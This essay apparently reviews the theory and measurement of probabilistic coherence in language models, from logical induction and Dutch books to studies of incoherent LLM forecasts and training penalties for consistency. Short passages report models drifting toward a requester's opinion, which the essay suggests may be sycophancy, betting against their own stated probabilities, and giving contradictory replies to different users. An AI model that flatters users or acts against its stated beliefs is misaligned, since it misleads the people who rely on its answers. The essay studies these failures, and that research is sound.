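A team that can change only x does best by raising it to 0.25, because going further would increase the penalty for disagreement by more than it reduces the error. A team that can change only y would then raise it to about 0.44. If the teams keep taking turns, each patch removes a quarter of the remaining error, so getting within 0.01 of the truth takes about 16 patches. Gradient descent on both answers raises them at the same pace, so the penalty for disagreement has no effect.

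Some penalties could also stop gradient descent. Suppose a model's outdated account of an event has a penalty of 1 and the correct account has a penalty of 0, but mixing the two confuses the model's other answers and raises the penalty to as much as 2. Every small step away from the outdated account increases the penalty, so gradient descent stays where it is. It is unclear how often this happens in large models. They have so many weights that some small change may nearly always reduce the penalty, and the randomness of training can carry them over a small rise in it.

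## What theorems say about correctors with limited resources

De Finetti's theorem puts no limit on the trader's skill. For any incoherent bookmaker, there is a set of bets that guarantees the trader a profit, however much logic it takes to find them. Real correctors have limited time and money. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proves what a population of limited traders can do to a set of beliefs. It deals with uncertainty about mathematics, where the problem with assuming unlimited traders is easiest to see.

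### Prices for mathematical claims

Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. That fact follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a coherent reasoner has to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who hasn't computed the digit would sensibly give it a 10% chance of being a 7. But if they sell tickets at 10 cents that pay a dollar if the digit is a 7, anyone who has computed it can buy them for a certain profit. To be fully coherent, a person would have to know every logical consequence of what they believe.

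Garrabrant and colleagues relax this demand. In their model, a reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 every day for a ticket on each mathematical claim, and the ticket is worth a dollar if the claim is true. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proven claims. The traders are computer programs that run in polynomial time, meaning their running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. The claims can also be about other programs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that prices the claim "my opponent will cooperate" while it is still looking for a proof.

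A "world" is any way of labeling every claim true or false, and the theorem prover gradually rules worlds out. A trader exploits the prices if its possible gains are unbounded while its possible losses stay bounded, counting only the worlds that remain each day. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits its prices.

This definition gives traders credit for arbitrage before any ticket pays. Suppose a trader buys ten tickets on one claim at 20 cents each and ten on another at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. The theorem prover then proves that at least one of the claims is true, although it will never prove either of them separately. The tickets are now worth at least $10 in every remaining world, so the trader has gained at least $5. On Polymarket, someone who buys a full set of Yes tickets for less than the set will pay has to wait for the question to resolve.

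### An algorithm that no trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a logical inductor from three parts, called MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm.

MarketMaker sets the day's prices based on one trader's strategy. If the trader would buy a ticket below 70 cents and sell it above 70 cents, MarketMaker sets the price at 70 cents and the trader doesn't trade. If the trader would buy at any price, MarketMaker sets the price at a dollar, which is the most a ticket can be worth.

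When there are many claims, their prices have to be set together. Suppose a rule raises each price when the trader buys and lowers it when the trader sells, but keeps every price within the range from $0 to $1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only claims priced at $1 and sells only claims priced at $0, so it can't gain in any world. MarketMaker searches for prices close enough to these to cap the trader's gain on day n at 2⁻ⁿ dollars, which keeps its total gain below a dollar.

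Brouwer's theorem requires the trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. If a trader could buy a full ticket on the claim "today's price for this claim is below 50 cents" at 49.9 cents and sell one at 50, no price would prevent the trader from profiting. With a continuous strategy, the trader's order has to shrink to zero somewhere between those two prices.

Budgeter takes a trader and a budget of b dollars, and makes a copy of the trader that can never lose more than b dollars in any remaining world. It shrinks trades that could push losses past this limit. It also permanently stops the copy from trading if the original trader's holdings were ever worth −b dollars or less in a world that remained at the time.

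TradingFirm combines all the traders into one. It lists every polynomial-time trader, starts trader k on day k, and runs one copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget b. It multiplies each copy's trades by 2^(−k−b) and adds them up, so trader 3 with a budget of $2 has a weight of 1/32. The weights add up to 1, and the weighted copies together can lose at most $2.

In the full algorithm, MarketMaker sets prices against TradingFirm. If some trader could exploit those prices, its losses would have a limit, so a copy with a large enough budget would make all the same trades and also gain without limit. The firm gets a fixed fraction of that copy's gains and can't lose more than $2 in total on the other copies, so it would gain without limit too. But MarketMaker keeps the firm's total gain below $1, so no trader can exploit the prices.

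### When a correct trader runs out of money

Budgeter can stop a trader that is right. Suppose a trader has found a pattern that yields one new true claim every day. The reasoner prices each claim at 50 cents, and the theorem prover takes 100 days to prove each one. If the trader buys one ticket a day, after 100 days it has spent $50 and none of the claims has been proved. All its tickets are worthless in some world that the proofs so far haven't ruled out. The first proof arrives a day later, but by then Budgeter has stopped every copy of the trader with a budget of $50 or less.

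| Days until each proof | Largest possible loss | Smallest budget that survives | Share of the trader's weight that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $5 | $6 | 1 in 32 |
| 20 | $10 | $11 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 40 | $20 | $21 | about 1 in a million |
| 100 | $50 | $51 | about 1 in a quadrillion |

As in Shleifer and Vishny's model, the trader's position looks worst just before it pays off. But here a fixed rule about possible losses is enough to cause the problem, without any investor losing confidence.

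A more patient trader could buy one ticket, wait for the proof, and only then buy the next. It would never risk more than 50 cents, so even its $1 copy would survive, but it would trade only once every 100 days. Garrabrant and colleagues use a trader like this to show that if a program can quickly generate a series of provable claims, the price of the nth claim on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs take.

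A trader that bets on a claim and its negation doesn't have to wait for a proof of either. Exactly one of the two is true in every remaining world, so the trader's gain counts immediately. But if a contradiction depends on a connection that hasn't been proved yet, betting on it looks risky until the proof arrives. Slow deduction therefore delays the correction of hidden contradictions much more than of obvious ones.

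A corrector with limited resources can keep retesting hypotheses instead of permanently stopping traders. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, 2023) studies agents that make decisions instead of only setting prices. A rational agent in this theory tests every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often, so a good hypothesis that does badly at first is always tested again. The agent follows the hypotheses that yield the rewards they predict.

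### Coherence in the limit

Even though Budgeter stops many correct traders, the prices of a logical inductor become fully coherent in the limit. For this to happen, each price must first converge. If a price kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60 cents and back, a trader could forever buy one ticket at the low price and sell it at the high one, with little risk.

The settled prices then have to obey the rules of probability. Suppose A and B can't both be true, but the price of "A or B" settles 5 cents above the sum of their separate prices. Once the theorem prover has proved that A and B conflict and the prices have almost stopped moving, a trader can make de Finetti's trade every day and keep nearly 5 cents each time. Nobody can know in advance which day is late enough to start, but TradingFirm's list contains a trader for every starting day and a copy for every budget, so at least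 one copy would gain without limit.

In Shleifer and Vishny's market, arbitrageurs never have enough capital to close the gap between price and value. In the logical induction algorithm, TradingFirm includes each trader at every budget size, although it gives large budgets tiny weights, and trading never ends. The algorithm also removes the coordination problem in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, because MarketMaker responds to all the traders' orders together.

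Removing bias can require prompt feedback. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a series of claims in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The claims in each block are either all true or all false, and no efficient program can predict which. A reasoner can do no better than give each claim 50%, but after a block of a billion true claims, its average credence is far too low. The researchers prove that such bias disappears if an efficient program can determine whether the earlier claims were true before the reasoner has to assign a probability to the next one. Without such feedback, the reasoner's average credence can keep alternating between too high and too low.

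### How long the limit takes

The proof also gives a limit on how much any one trader can gain. TradingFirm gains less than $1 in total, and the other copies lose at most $2, so the copy of trader k with budget b must gain less than:

3 × 2^(k+b) dollars

Suppose trader number 20 looks for claims where the reasoner gives 0.6 to both the claim and its negation. With the same bets as in the rain example, it gains 10 cents a day without risk, so a $1 budget is enough. The formula limits its total gain to about $6.3 million, which would allow it to collect its 10 cents on almost 63 million days, or about 170,000 years. The actual number of days may be far smaller, but the proof doesn't guarantee that. Each place further down the list doubles the limit, and a useful strategy could easily be thousands of places down.

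This limits how many days the trader can profit, but not when those days come. No program can calculate, for every provable claim and every threshold below $1, a day after which the claim's price stays above the threshold. Such a program would make it possible to decide whether any given claim has a proof, which logicians have shown no program can do for every claim. One would wait for either a proof or a price at or below a threshold after the day calculated for it. A claim without a proof would eventually have such a price, because a logical inductor's price for it settles below $1.

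Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm's runtime "abysmal", partly because MarketMaker finds prices by trying one set after another. In a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues also acknowledge that the convergence bounds are poor. Waiting can substitute for stronger traders, but it takes a very long time. According to *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, if polynomial-time traders cannot exploit the prices, then exponential-time traders cannot exploit the prices on a much sparser series of days. The theorem therefore guarantees little about how coherent a reasoner will be at any particular time.

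Researchers can prove more useful limits on error if they test for fewer kinds of it. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) surveys algorithms that choose each forecast to correct past mistakes, much as MarketMaker chooses prices to cancel a trader's order. In *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (2026), the total error on a chosen set of tests grows only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so the average error after 10,000 forecasts is about a tenth of what it was after 100. If an opponent chooses the outcomes, no method can generally achieve this rate for calibration, which requires, for example, that claims given a 70% chance come true 70% of the time.

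### Why full coherence is hard to check

Finding the best Dutch book is quick when there are few possible outcomes, because the linear program needs one constraint for each. But n yes-or-no claims can have up to 2ⁿ outcomes, so 30 claims can have about a billion, and 300 can have more outcomes than the observable universe has atoms.

No known method checks coherence quickly in every case. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) explains that de Finetti's test of coherence is equivalent to probabilistic satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any probability distribution fits a given set of probabilities for logical formulas. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) gives a short proof that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also yield fast methods for a large class of other hard problems. If all the probabilities are 1, the problem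 becomes deciding whether all the formulas can be true together, which computer scientists already know is NP-hard.

Suppose a model is certain of each of several hundred rules for a school's timetable. Its credences are coherent only if some timetable obeys all the rules, so a quick way to check coherence would also be a quick way to tell whether such a timetable exists. Coherence can still be easy to confirm with the right hint. If some probability distribution fits K credences, then so does one with at most K + 1 outcomes, and a list of those outcomes and their probabilities is quick to check.

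An agent with limited resources can be fully coherent. A weather service, for example, could simulate 100 possible versions of tomorrow and report the share in which each event happens. Its answers would always be coherent because they all come from the same 100 simulations, and nobody would have to check them. In the single-author preprint *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) concludes that any agent with limited resources can be coherent only up to a point, which goes further than the preprint's result allows. NP-hardness is a problem for a corrector who has to check answers that a model produced another way, and only in the worst cases.

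### A ladder of partial coherence

Dragonevskiy suggests checking coherence in levels, where a trader at level k can trade on at most k logically linked claims. At level 2, a trader can compare a claim with its negation, or two wordings of the same claim. At level 3, it can also compare "A and B" with A and B separately, or check that if X is taller than Y and Y is taller than Z, X is taller than Z. The arbitrage profit at level k is the largest profit that a trader at that level can guarantee. It never falls as k rises, and it reaches the full arbitrage profit once k covers all the claims.

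For any fixed k, the time this takes grows only polynomially with the number of claims. A thousand claims form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million sets of three, and each set has only a few possible outcomes.

Passing one level doesn't guarantee anything about the next. Suppose an odd number of people sit around a table and each votes yes or no. At least one pair of neighbors must vote the same way. But a model gives a 90% chance, for every pair of neighbors, that the two will vote differently. If we leave out any one pair, the remaining credences are coherent. Only a trader who bets on all the pairs together can make a Dutch book, by selling an equal share of a ticket on each:

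| People at the table | Claims the trader must combine | Arbitrage profit | Sets of that size among 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.233 | 166 million |
| 5 | 5 | 0.100 | 8 trillion |
| 7 | 7 | 0.043 | 190 quadrillion |

In this example, contradictions that involve more claims are harder to find and less profitable, so a corrector with a limited budget would do well to start with those that involve the fewest claims.

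Dragonevskiy shows that moving to the nearest credences that pass a given level of partial coherence lowers the squared-error penalty in every outcome, just as moving to full coherence does. *Computational Complexity and the Nature of Quantum Mechanics (Extended version)* (2019) takes a similar approach in physics, replacing coherence with a weaker version that a computer can check in polynomial time.

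Dragonevskiy also predicts that a model trained against level-k traders will become more coherent on new examples up to level k, but not at level k + 1. The theorem doesn't imply this, and only experiments can show how far the effects of such training generalize.

### Training on authors who disagree

Even the lowest level of the ladder includes contradictions that ordinary training doesn't remove. Dragonevskiy proves that a model can predict its training text perfectly and still assign different credences to the same claim when the wording changes.

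Suppose two authors write equal amounts of text. One always asserts a claim and the other always denies it. The first usually writes formally and the second usually writes casually:

| | Formal texts | Casual texts |
|---|---|---|
| First author (asserts the claim) | 650 | 350 |
| Second author (denies the claim) | 350 | 650 |
| Share of texts that assert the claim | 65% | 35% |

Let ρ measure how strongly style is correlated with author, so that each author uses their usual style with probability (1 + ρ)/2. Here ρ is 0.3. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a formal text comes from the first author is:

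½ × (1 + ρ)/2 ÷ [½ × (1 + ρ)/2 + ½ × (1 − ρ)/2] = (1 + ρ)/2

For a casual text, the same calculation gives (1 − ρ)/2. The best prediction is therefore that a formal text asserts the claim with probability 0.65 and a casual text with probability 0.35.

Training rewards exactly these numbers. The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. If a model gives probability q to the assertion in formal texts, its average penalty there is:

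−0.65 ln q − 0.35 ln(1 − q)

The slope of the penalty is −0.65/q + 0.35/(1 − q), which is zero when q is 0.65. The penalty there is about 0.647. A model that answered 0.5 in both styles would be consistent but have a higher penalty, about 0.693. More data or a larger model would only bring the credences closer to 0.65 and 0.35.

A trader can sell the model a ticket on the claim for 65 cents in a formal conversation and buy one from it for 35 cents in a casual one. The payouts cancel whether or not the claim is true, so the trader keeps 30 cents. Dragonevskiy gives the profit on this pair of one-ticket bets as ρ, or 0.30. Since the trader stakes two tickets, the arbitrage profit per unit staked is 0.15, which is also the distance from each credence to 0.5.

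This result is consistent with Predd and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set scores better. The theorem applies to forecasts of the same events. Here training scores forecasts of what a formal writer will say and what a casual writer will say, which are different events. The two numbers contradict each other only when people treat both as the probability that the claim is true.

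Goldstein's example also involves authors who disagree, but its contradictions arise because the model picks the most likely answer to each question separately. In Dragonevskiy's theorem, the model's credences are coherent within each style, so a corrector who tested the model only in formal English would find no incoherence.

The contradiction shrinks when the authors mostly agree. If 90% of the text came from authors who assert the claim, with the same link between style and opinion, the credences would be about 0.94 and 0.83, and the arbitrage profit would fall to about 0.06. At 99% agreement, the profit would be less than 0.01. So we should expect the largest contradictions of this kind on disputed claims.

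One objection is that the model is rational to use style as evidence, because style does indicate who wrote a text. Dragonevskiy accepts this for the training text but replies that it changes once people use the model. When a user asks a question casually, their choice of wording isn't evidence about whether the claim is true. Even if formal writers are more reliable, that is a reason to trust what they assert however the user words the question.

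The reply holds only if the two wordings mean the same thing. Someone who asks about the legal drinking age in German rather than English may mean a different country, in which case the answer should change. Dragonevskiy therefore applies the constraint only to wordings that the model's deployer has declared equivalent.

The proof applies to a model that has learned to predict its text perfectly and has received no further training. Dragonevskiy argues that only a penalty for disagreement between contexts can remove the contradiction. That is right if the model learns only to predict this text. Further training that rewards true answers in both styles could also bring the two credences together, but only where the trainers know the truth. If nobody can settle a claim yet, the trainers can still ask about it in both styles and penalize any difference between the answers.

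## How incoherent current language models are

Even if training leaves contradictions in a model, they might be too small to matter. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* that models often broke the rules of probability, in ways that resembled human mistakes. Models have improved a great deal since then. The most direct evidence on newer models comes from Andrews and Sarkar, who tested fifteen models on share forecasts.

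### Fourteen questions about one share

Andrews and Sarkar chose 100 cases, each a share on a particular date in the second half of 2025. For each case, they gave a model the share's last 60 daily returns, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, but not the company's name. The next day's return could fall into one of four ranges: below −1, −1 to 0, 0 to 1, or 1 and above. These ranges combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, such as "below 0" or "not between 0 and 1". The model gave a probability for each event in a separate session, without access to its other answers. Andrews and Sarkar then used a linear program to calculate the arbitrage profit on all 14 answers together.

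Most of the experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released before any of the forecast dates. Its average arbitrage profit was 0.0021, and the profit reached 0.01 in 6 of the 100 cases. The earlier example from this study, with a profit of about 0.011, was therefore unusually incoherent. Rounding can't explain the contradictions, because the model answered to four decimal places, and rounding at that precision creates a profit of at most 0.00005.

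The other fourteen models included Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. The least coherent of the fifteen was Mistral Small 3.2, with an average profit of 0.1994. That is about a hundred times the figure for GPT-OSS-120B, and about as incoherent as giving a probability of 0.7 to both rain and no rain.

Accuracy varied much less across models, with average Brier scores from 0.1966 to 0.2157 (lower is better). The scores had little room to differ because daily returns are hard to predict. If returns followed a normal distribution, even a forecaster who knew the exact odds would score about 0.205.

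The more coherent models tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation between coherence and accuracy was 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This doesn't show that coherence made the forecasts more accurate, since better training could improve both.

### What makes the answers less coherent

Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions they asked GPT-OSS-120B. Adding questions about two shares together, such as the chance that both fall sharply, raised the average profit by 0.0024. Extra questions can never lower the profit, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely the questions were linked.

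In a linked set, the model gave the probability that share A falls sharply, and the probability of this happening together with each of share B's four possible ranges. The four joint probabilities have to add up to the first probability. In the other sets, the joint questions were about different ranges of share A, so the answers did not have to add up in this way. The profit was about 0.001 higher for the linked sets, and about 0.002 higher in a similar test with one share over two days.

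Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. The researchers added a short note from the person requesting the forecast, and some notes raised the profit about tenfold. The largest increases came from a note in which the requester admitted to knowing little about forecasting but guessed 70%, and from one in which the requester felt optimistic about the share. Even the note "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made the answers less coherent.

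This could happen if the model moves every answer slightly toward the number it has just read. If it moved each probability 5% of the way toward 0.7, the probabilities of an event and its complement would add up to 1.02, and a trader could make 0.01 per unit staked.

Relevant information could also do harm. A news headline about the company and instructions for making the forecast each raised the profit considerably, but a summary of how often past returns had fallen in each range lowered it.

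Asking all 14 questions in one session was the most informative change. It cut the profit almost to the level that rounding would produce. GPT-OSS-120B can therefore give coherent answers to these questions, but it usually doesn't when asked them one at a time.

Its contradictions were also stable. When Andrews and Sarkar asked the questions in five rounds, 95% of the answers were the same every time, and averaging the rounds made the answers only slightly more coherent. Most of the incoherence is therefore systematic, and asking again won't remove it. They tested only one model and one kind of forecast, so other models may behave differently.

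### Forecasts of public events

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues had already tested older models on questions about politics, business and other news. They took some questions from forecasting websites and generated others from news articles. They then built groups of logically related questions and applied ten consistency checks.

Their measure also uses a trader's guaranteed profit, but the trader deals with an automated market maker that adjusts its prices by a logarithmic rule. If a model gives credence a to a claim and b to its negation, the profit is:

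−2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)]

For credences of 0.5 and 0.6, this profit is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues used as the threshold for failing a check. For 0.5 and 0.51, it is about 0.0001. The measure is stricter near certainty. Credences of 0.89 and 0.01 give a profit of about 0.057, whereas Andrews and Sarkar's measure would give 0.05 both for them and for 0.5 and 0.6.

OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, failed many of the checks:

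| Rule | Failures on questions from forecasting sites | Failures on questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation add up to 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Two wordings of a claim get the same probability | 56% | 53% |
| A claim is at least as likely as anything that implies it | 27% | 18% |
| The chance of A, times the chance of B if A happens, equals the chance of both | 41% | 66% |

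Some checks predicted accuracy much better than others. Across the forecasters, failures of the rule in the last row correlated with Brier scores at 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For the negation rule, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. A developer who wanted to judge forecasts before knowing the outcomes would learn little from checking negations alone.

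Paleka and colleagues also built ArbitrageForecaster, a program that corrects a model's forecasts without retraining the model. It prompts the model with related questions, finds consistent probabilities close to the model's answers, and returns the adjusted forecast. With GPT-4o mini, the program reduced the kind of contradiction it targeted, but it didn't reliably reduce other kinds or make the forecasts more accurate.

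This is compatible with Predd and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem is about moving a whole set of answers at once and ArbitrageForecaster returns only one adjusted answer at a time. For example, if a model gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 to three successive rewordings of a claim, the program might return 0.55 for the first wording and 0.65 for the second, which still differ. Paleka and colleagues also warn that a model trained on such checks could learn to satisfy them without forecasting better. A model that answered 50% to every question would pass several of them.

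### New evidence and bets

A model should also update its credences consistently when it gets new evidence. Suppose it assigns a 30% probability to a patient having diabetes, and rates the patient's test results as three times as likely for someone with diabetes as for someone without. By Bayes' rule, the odds should rise from 3:7 to 9:7, a probability of about 56%. If the model gives 90%, it contradicts its earlier numbers.

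In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models this way on 767 patient records. They showed each model some of a patient's measurements, asked whether the patient had diabetes, then revealed the rest and asked again. They also asked how likely the new measurements were with and without diabetes, and calculated what the second answer should have been.

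The average squared gap between the calculated and actual answers ranged from 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which correspond to typical gaps of about 24 and 50 percentage points. For every model except GPT-4o, the second answer predicted the diagnosis worse than the first, even though the model had more information by then.

The models had to answer with a single letter, and the researchers recorded the probability each model gave that letter. Models that can reason before answering might do better. The calculation also relies on the models' estimates of how likely the measurements were, which may be harder to judge than the diagnosis.

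A second experiment tested whether models act on their credences. Pal and colleagues asked models for the probability of events on Metaculus, a forecasting website. They showed each model the site's probability as a market price and asked it to bet. A model that believes an event is 60% likely should bet on it if the price implies 45%. Each model bet on the side favored by its stated probability at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against their own probability more than half the time.

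Seeing the price might have changed a model's probability estimate, but that only partly excuses its bet. If the estimate moves from 60% partway toward a price of 45%, it still implies that the event is underpriced. The excuse works better when the stated probability was already close to the price, because a small change could then reverse the bet. All but one of the models also chose the right side when betting on a fair coin at unfair odds, so most understood the task.

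This result weakens the link between credences and prices. If a model's bets don't follow its stated probabilities, making those probabilities coherent may not protect it from a sure loss.

Pal and colleagues also told models that their answers were wrong and checked whether the models gave up less confident answers more readily. On a scale where 1 is perfectly consistent, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.04 when the researchers took its confidence from the probability of a single word, and 0.59 when they took it from how often repeated answers agreed. Some of the inconsistency in such studies may therefore come from how researchers measure confidence.

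### One belief behind many answers

Newer models seem to act on their beliefs more consistently. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some questions called for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test a patient.

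Smolin and Wilder assumed that all of a model's answers about a case reflect a single number, its degree of belief. They estimated this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions correctly ranked pairs of answers about 80% to 95% of the time. The most capable models were also much less likely to change their decisions when the same choice came in a different form.

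These models could still contradict themselves. The test requires a model's answers to rise and fall together, which is a weaker condition than coherence. For example, a model that added 0.1 to every probability would be easy to predict from one question to the next, but if rain had an even chance, it would give 0.6 to both rain and no rain. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) similarly argues that beliefs can guide decisions without fully obeying the rules of probability.

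### Error-incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use "incoherence" for a different quantity. They wanted to know whether advanced AI is more likely to fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. To study this, they gave models the same task many times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

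error-incoherence = total variance / total error

A model can have a high arbitrage profit and no error-incoherence, or the reverse. The table shows two invented models on a day when it rains, with squared error as the penalty:

| Answers for rain and no rain | Arbitrage profit in each attempt | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 every time | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 in half the attempts, 0.9 and 0.1 in the other half | 0 | 0.39 |

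GPT-OSS-120B is closer to the model in the top row, since its answers contradict one another but hardly vary between attempts.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per task. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Models often reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy.

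Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, and those results were very noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger of these models made smaller errors, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so error-incoherence rose.

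Averaging several attempts reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts but didn't change the bias. Averaging would do little for GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions, and it is often impractical for an AI that can't undo its actions in the world.

### The dispute over the hot mess

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that error-incoherence fell or stayed the same as models grew in most of Anthropic's experiments. RobertM also argues that the measure is a poor guide to danger. A model with a tiny bias and a small variance would count as very incoherent even if it almost never failed, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. AI companies are also working hard to build systems that can do long tasks reliably, so RobertM sees little reason to expect future AI to be erratic.

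Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that this last argument confuses the amount of error with how it divides between bias and variance. Laboratories work hard to reduce total error but put hardly any pressure on that division. If training cuts squared bias from 0.40 to 0.05 and variance from 0.10 to 0.05, total error falls from 0.50 to 0.10, but error-incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Similarly, contradictions between credences add to the total penalty, but training rarely targets them separately.

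Hägele and colleagues accepted some of the criticism. One of them wrote that calling the quantity "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. In their revised blog post about the paper, they describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent and call the effect of task length their most robust finding.

There is also a mathematical problem with comparing models of different accuracy. Take a question with two possible answers, count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and let p be the share of attempts that are right. The average squared error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error gives:

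error-incoherence = p

A model that improves from 60% to 90% correct therefore goes from 0.6 to 0.9 on this measure, even though it contradicts itself less. The chance that two of its attempts disagree falls from 48% to 18%.

In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) found much the same problem with the logarithmic version that Hägele and colleagues mainly used. They reanalyzed Hägele and colleagues' data on three families of open models using four other measures of inconsistency, such as how often two attempts at a question disagree. All four fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family, even on the hardest questions. This is a strong reason to doubt that larger models are less consistent.

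The evidence for an effect of reasoning length is stronger, because the longer and shorter attempts at each question were about equally accurate. But *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one. If so, the pattern could reflect the questions rather than the models.

### Models that change their positions

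Graham and colleagues also looked for contradictions that are hard to excuse. They wrote 175 clear questions with high stakes or obvious answers, such as whether it is safe to drive home after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times and used another model to group the answers into incompatible positions.

Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, so variation in answers to harder or vaguer questions may exaggerate how often these models contradict themselves. But a low score doesn't show that their probabilities are coherent, because this test compares answers to the same question, not to related questions as the share forecasts do.

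Training can create contradictions as well as remove them. One of these models, GPT-4.1, became much less consistent after further training on narrow material. When trained on insecure computer code, it gave the equivalent of about 2.4 positions per question, and it described itself in five incompatible ways when asked 20 times who it was. Some of the narrowly trained models also got worse at arithmetic, but others became inconsistent without getting worse at it. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary material returned consistency to normal in both cases where the researchers tried it.

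### Which limit preserved the contradictions

All fifteen models still made incoherent share forecasts after training. Any of the limits to correction could leave similar contradictions, so the forecasts don't show why the incoherence survived.

Removing a contradiction might reduce a model's error too little for training to do it. For a set of answers with an arbitrage profit of 0.002, moving to the nearest coherent set is guaranteed to reduce squared error by at most 0.000004 per answer, out of a total of about 0.2. Ordinary training could easily miss a gain that small. But for a set of 14 answers with a profit of 0.2, the guaranteed reduction is between 0.003 and 0.04 per answer. A weak incentive is therefore a better explanation for GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions than for Mistral Small 3.2's.

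GPT-OSS-120B was almost perfectly coherent when it saw all the questions together, which suggests that training may never have compared its answers across sessions. Another possible explanation is that a model doesn't work out a full set of consistent probabilities when it has only one question to answer. Andrews and Sarkar suggest that training models to reason through related events could help, whatever the cause.

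The evidence on horizons is similarly unclear. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about a single day's return, the average profit was 0.0021 for the next day and 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077 for a day two, five and ten years ahead. Short training horizons could explain the higher figures, since nobody can yet score forecasts that far ahead. But the profit didn't grow between two years and ten, and the long-range questions were also more complicated, because the model had to assume that the share would still be on the market.

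If raters rewarded the model for agreeing with people, that misleading feedback might explain why a requester's optimism made the forecasts less coherent. It explains the effect of the phone battery level less naturally, because a battery level isn't anyone's opinion about the share. The model may have learned from ordinary text that a number is often followed by similar ones. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train copies of the same model that differ only in their feedback, budget or horizon.

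## Experiments that train models to be coherent

Training experiments can test whether these contradictions survive because nothing in training compares a model's answers with one another. If that is the cause, a penalty for inconsistent answers should remove them. Researchers have recently proposed several such penalties and tried a few on small models.

### Penalties for contradiction

Andrews proposes asking a model about a group of logically linked events and penalizing it during training in proportion to the arbitrage profit available on its answers. Asking the same question in several wordings would also penalize disagreement between the wordings, and a second model could search for questions on which the first does badly.

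A penalty on arbitrage profit pushes as hard against a small contradiction as against a large one, whereas squared error pushes less as the contradiction shrinks. If a model's credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1 + e, the avoidable squared error is e²/2, which has a slope of e, and the arbitrage profit is e/2, which always has a slope of 1/2. If the model gives 0.51 to both claims, e is 0.02, and the penalty on profit pushes 25 times as hard as squared error with the same weight.

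Andrews cites training runs that made models more coherent but doesn't report a new one. For example, Betz and Richardson improved the coherence of models trained on artificial data by training them further on their own output.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a broader proposal. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it misses faults that only a comparison would reveal, such as a sycophantic model's contradictory replies to two users. One remedy is to add a term to the training objective:

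objective = usual score + λ × consistency score

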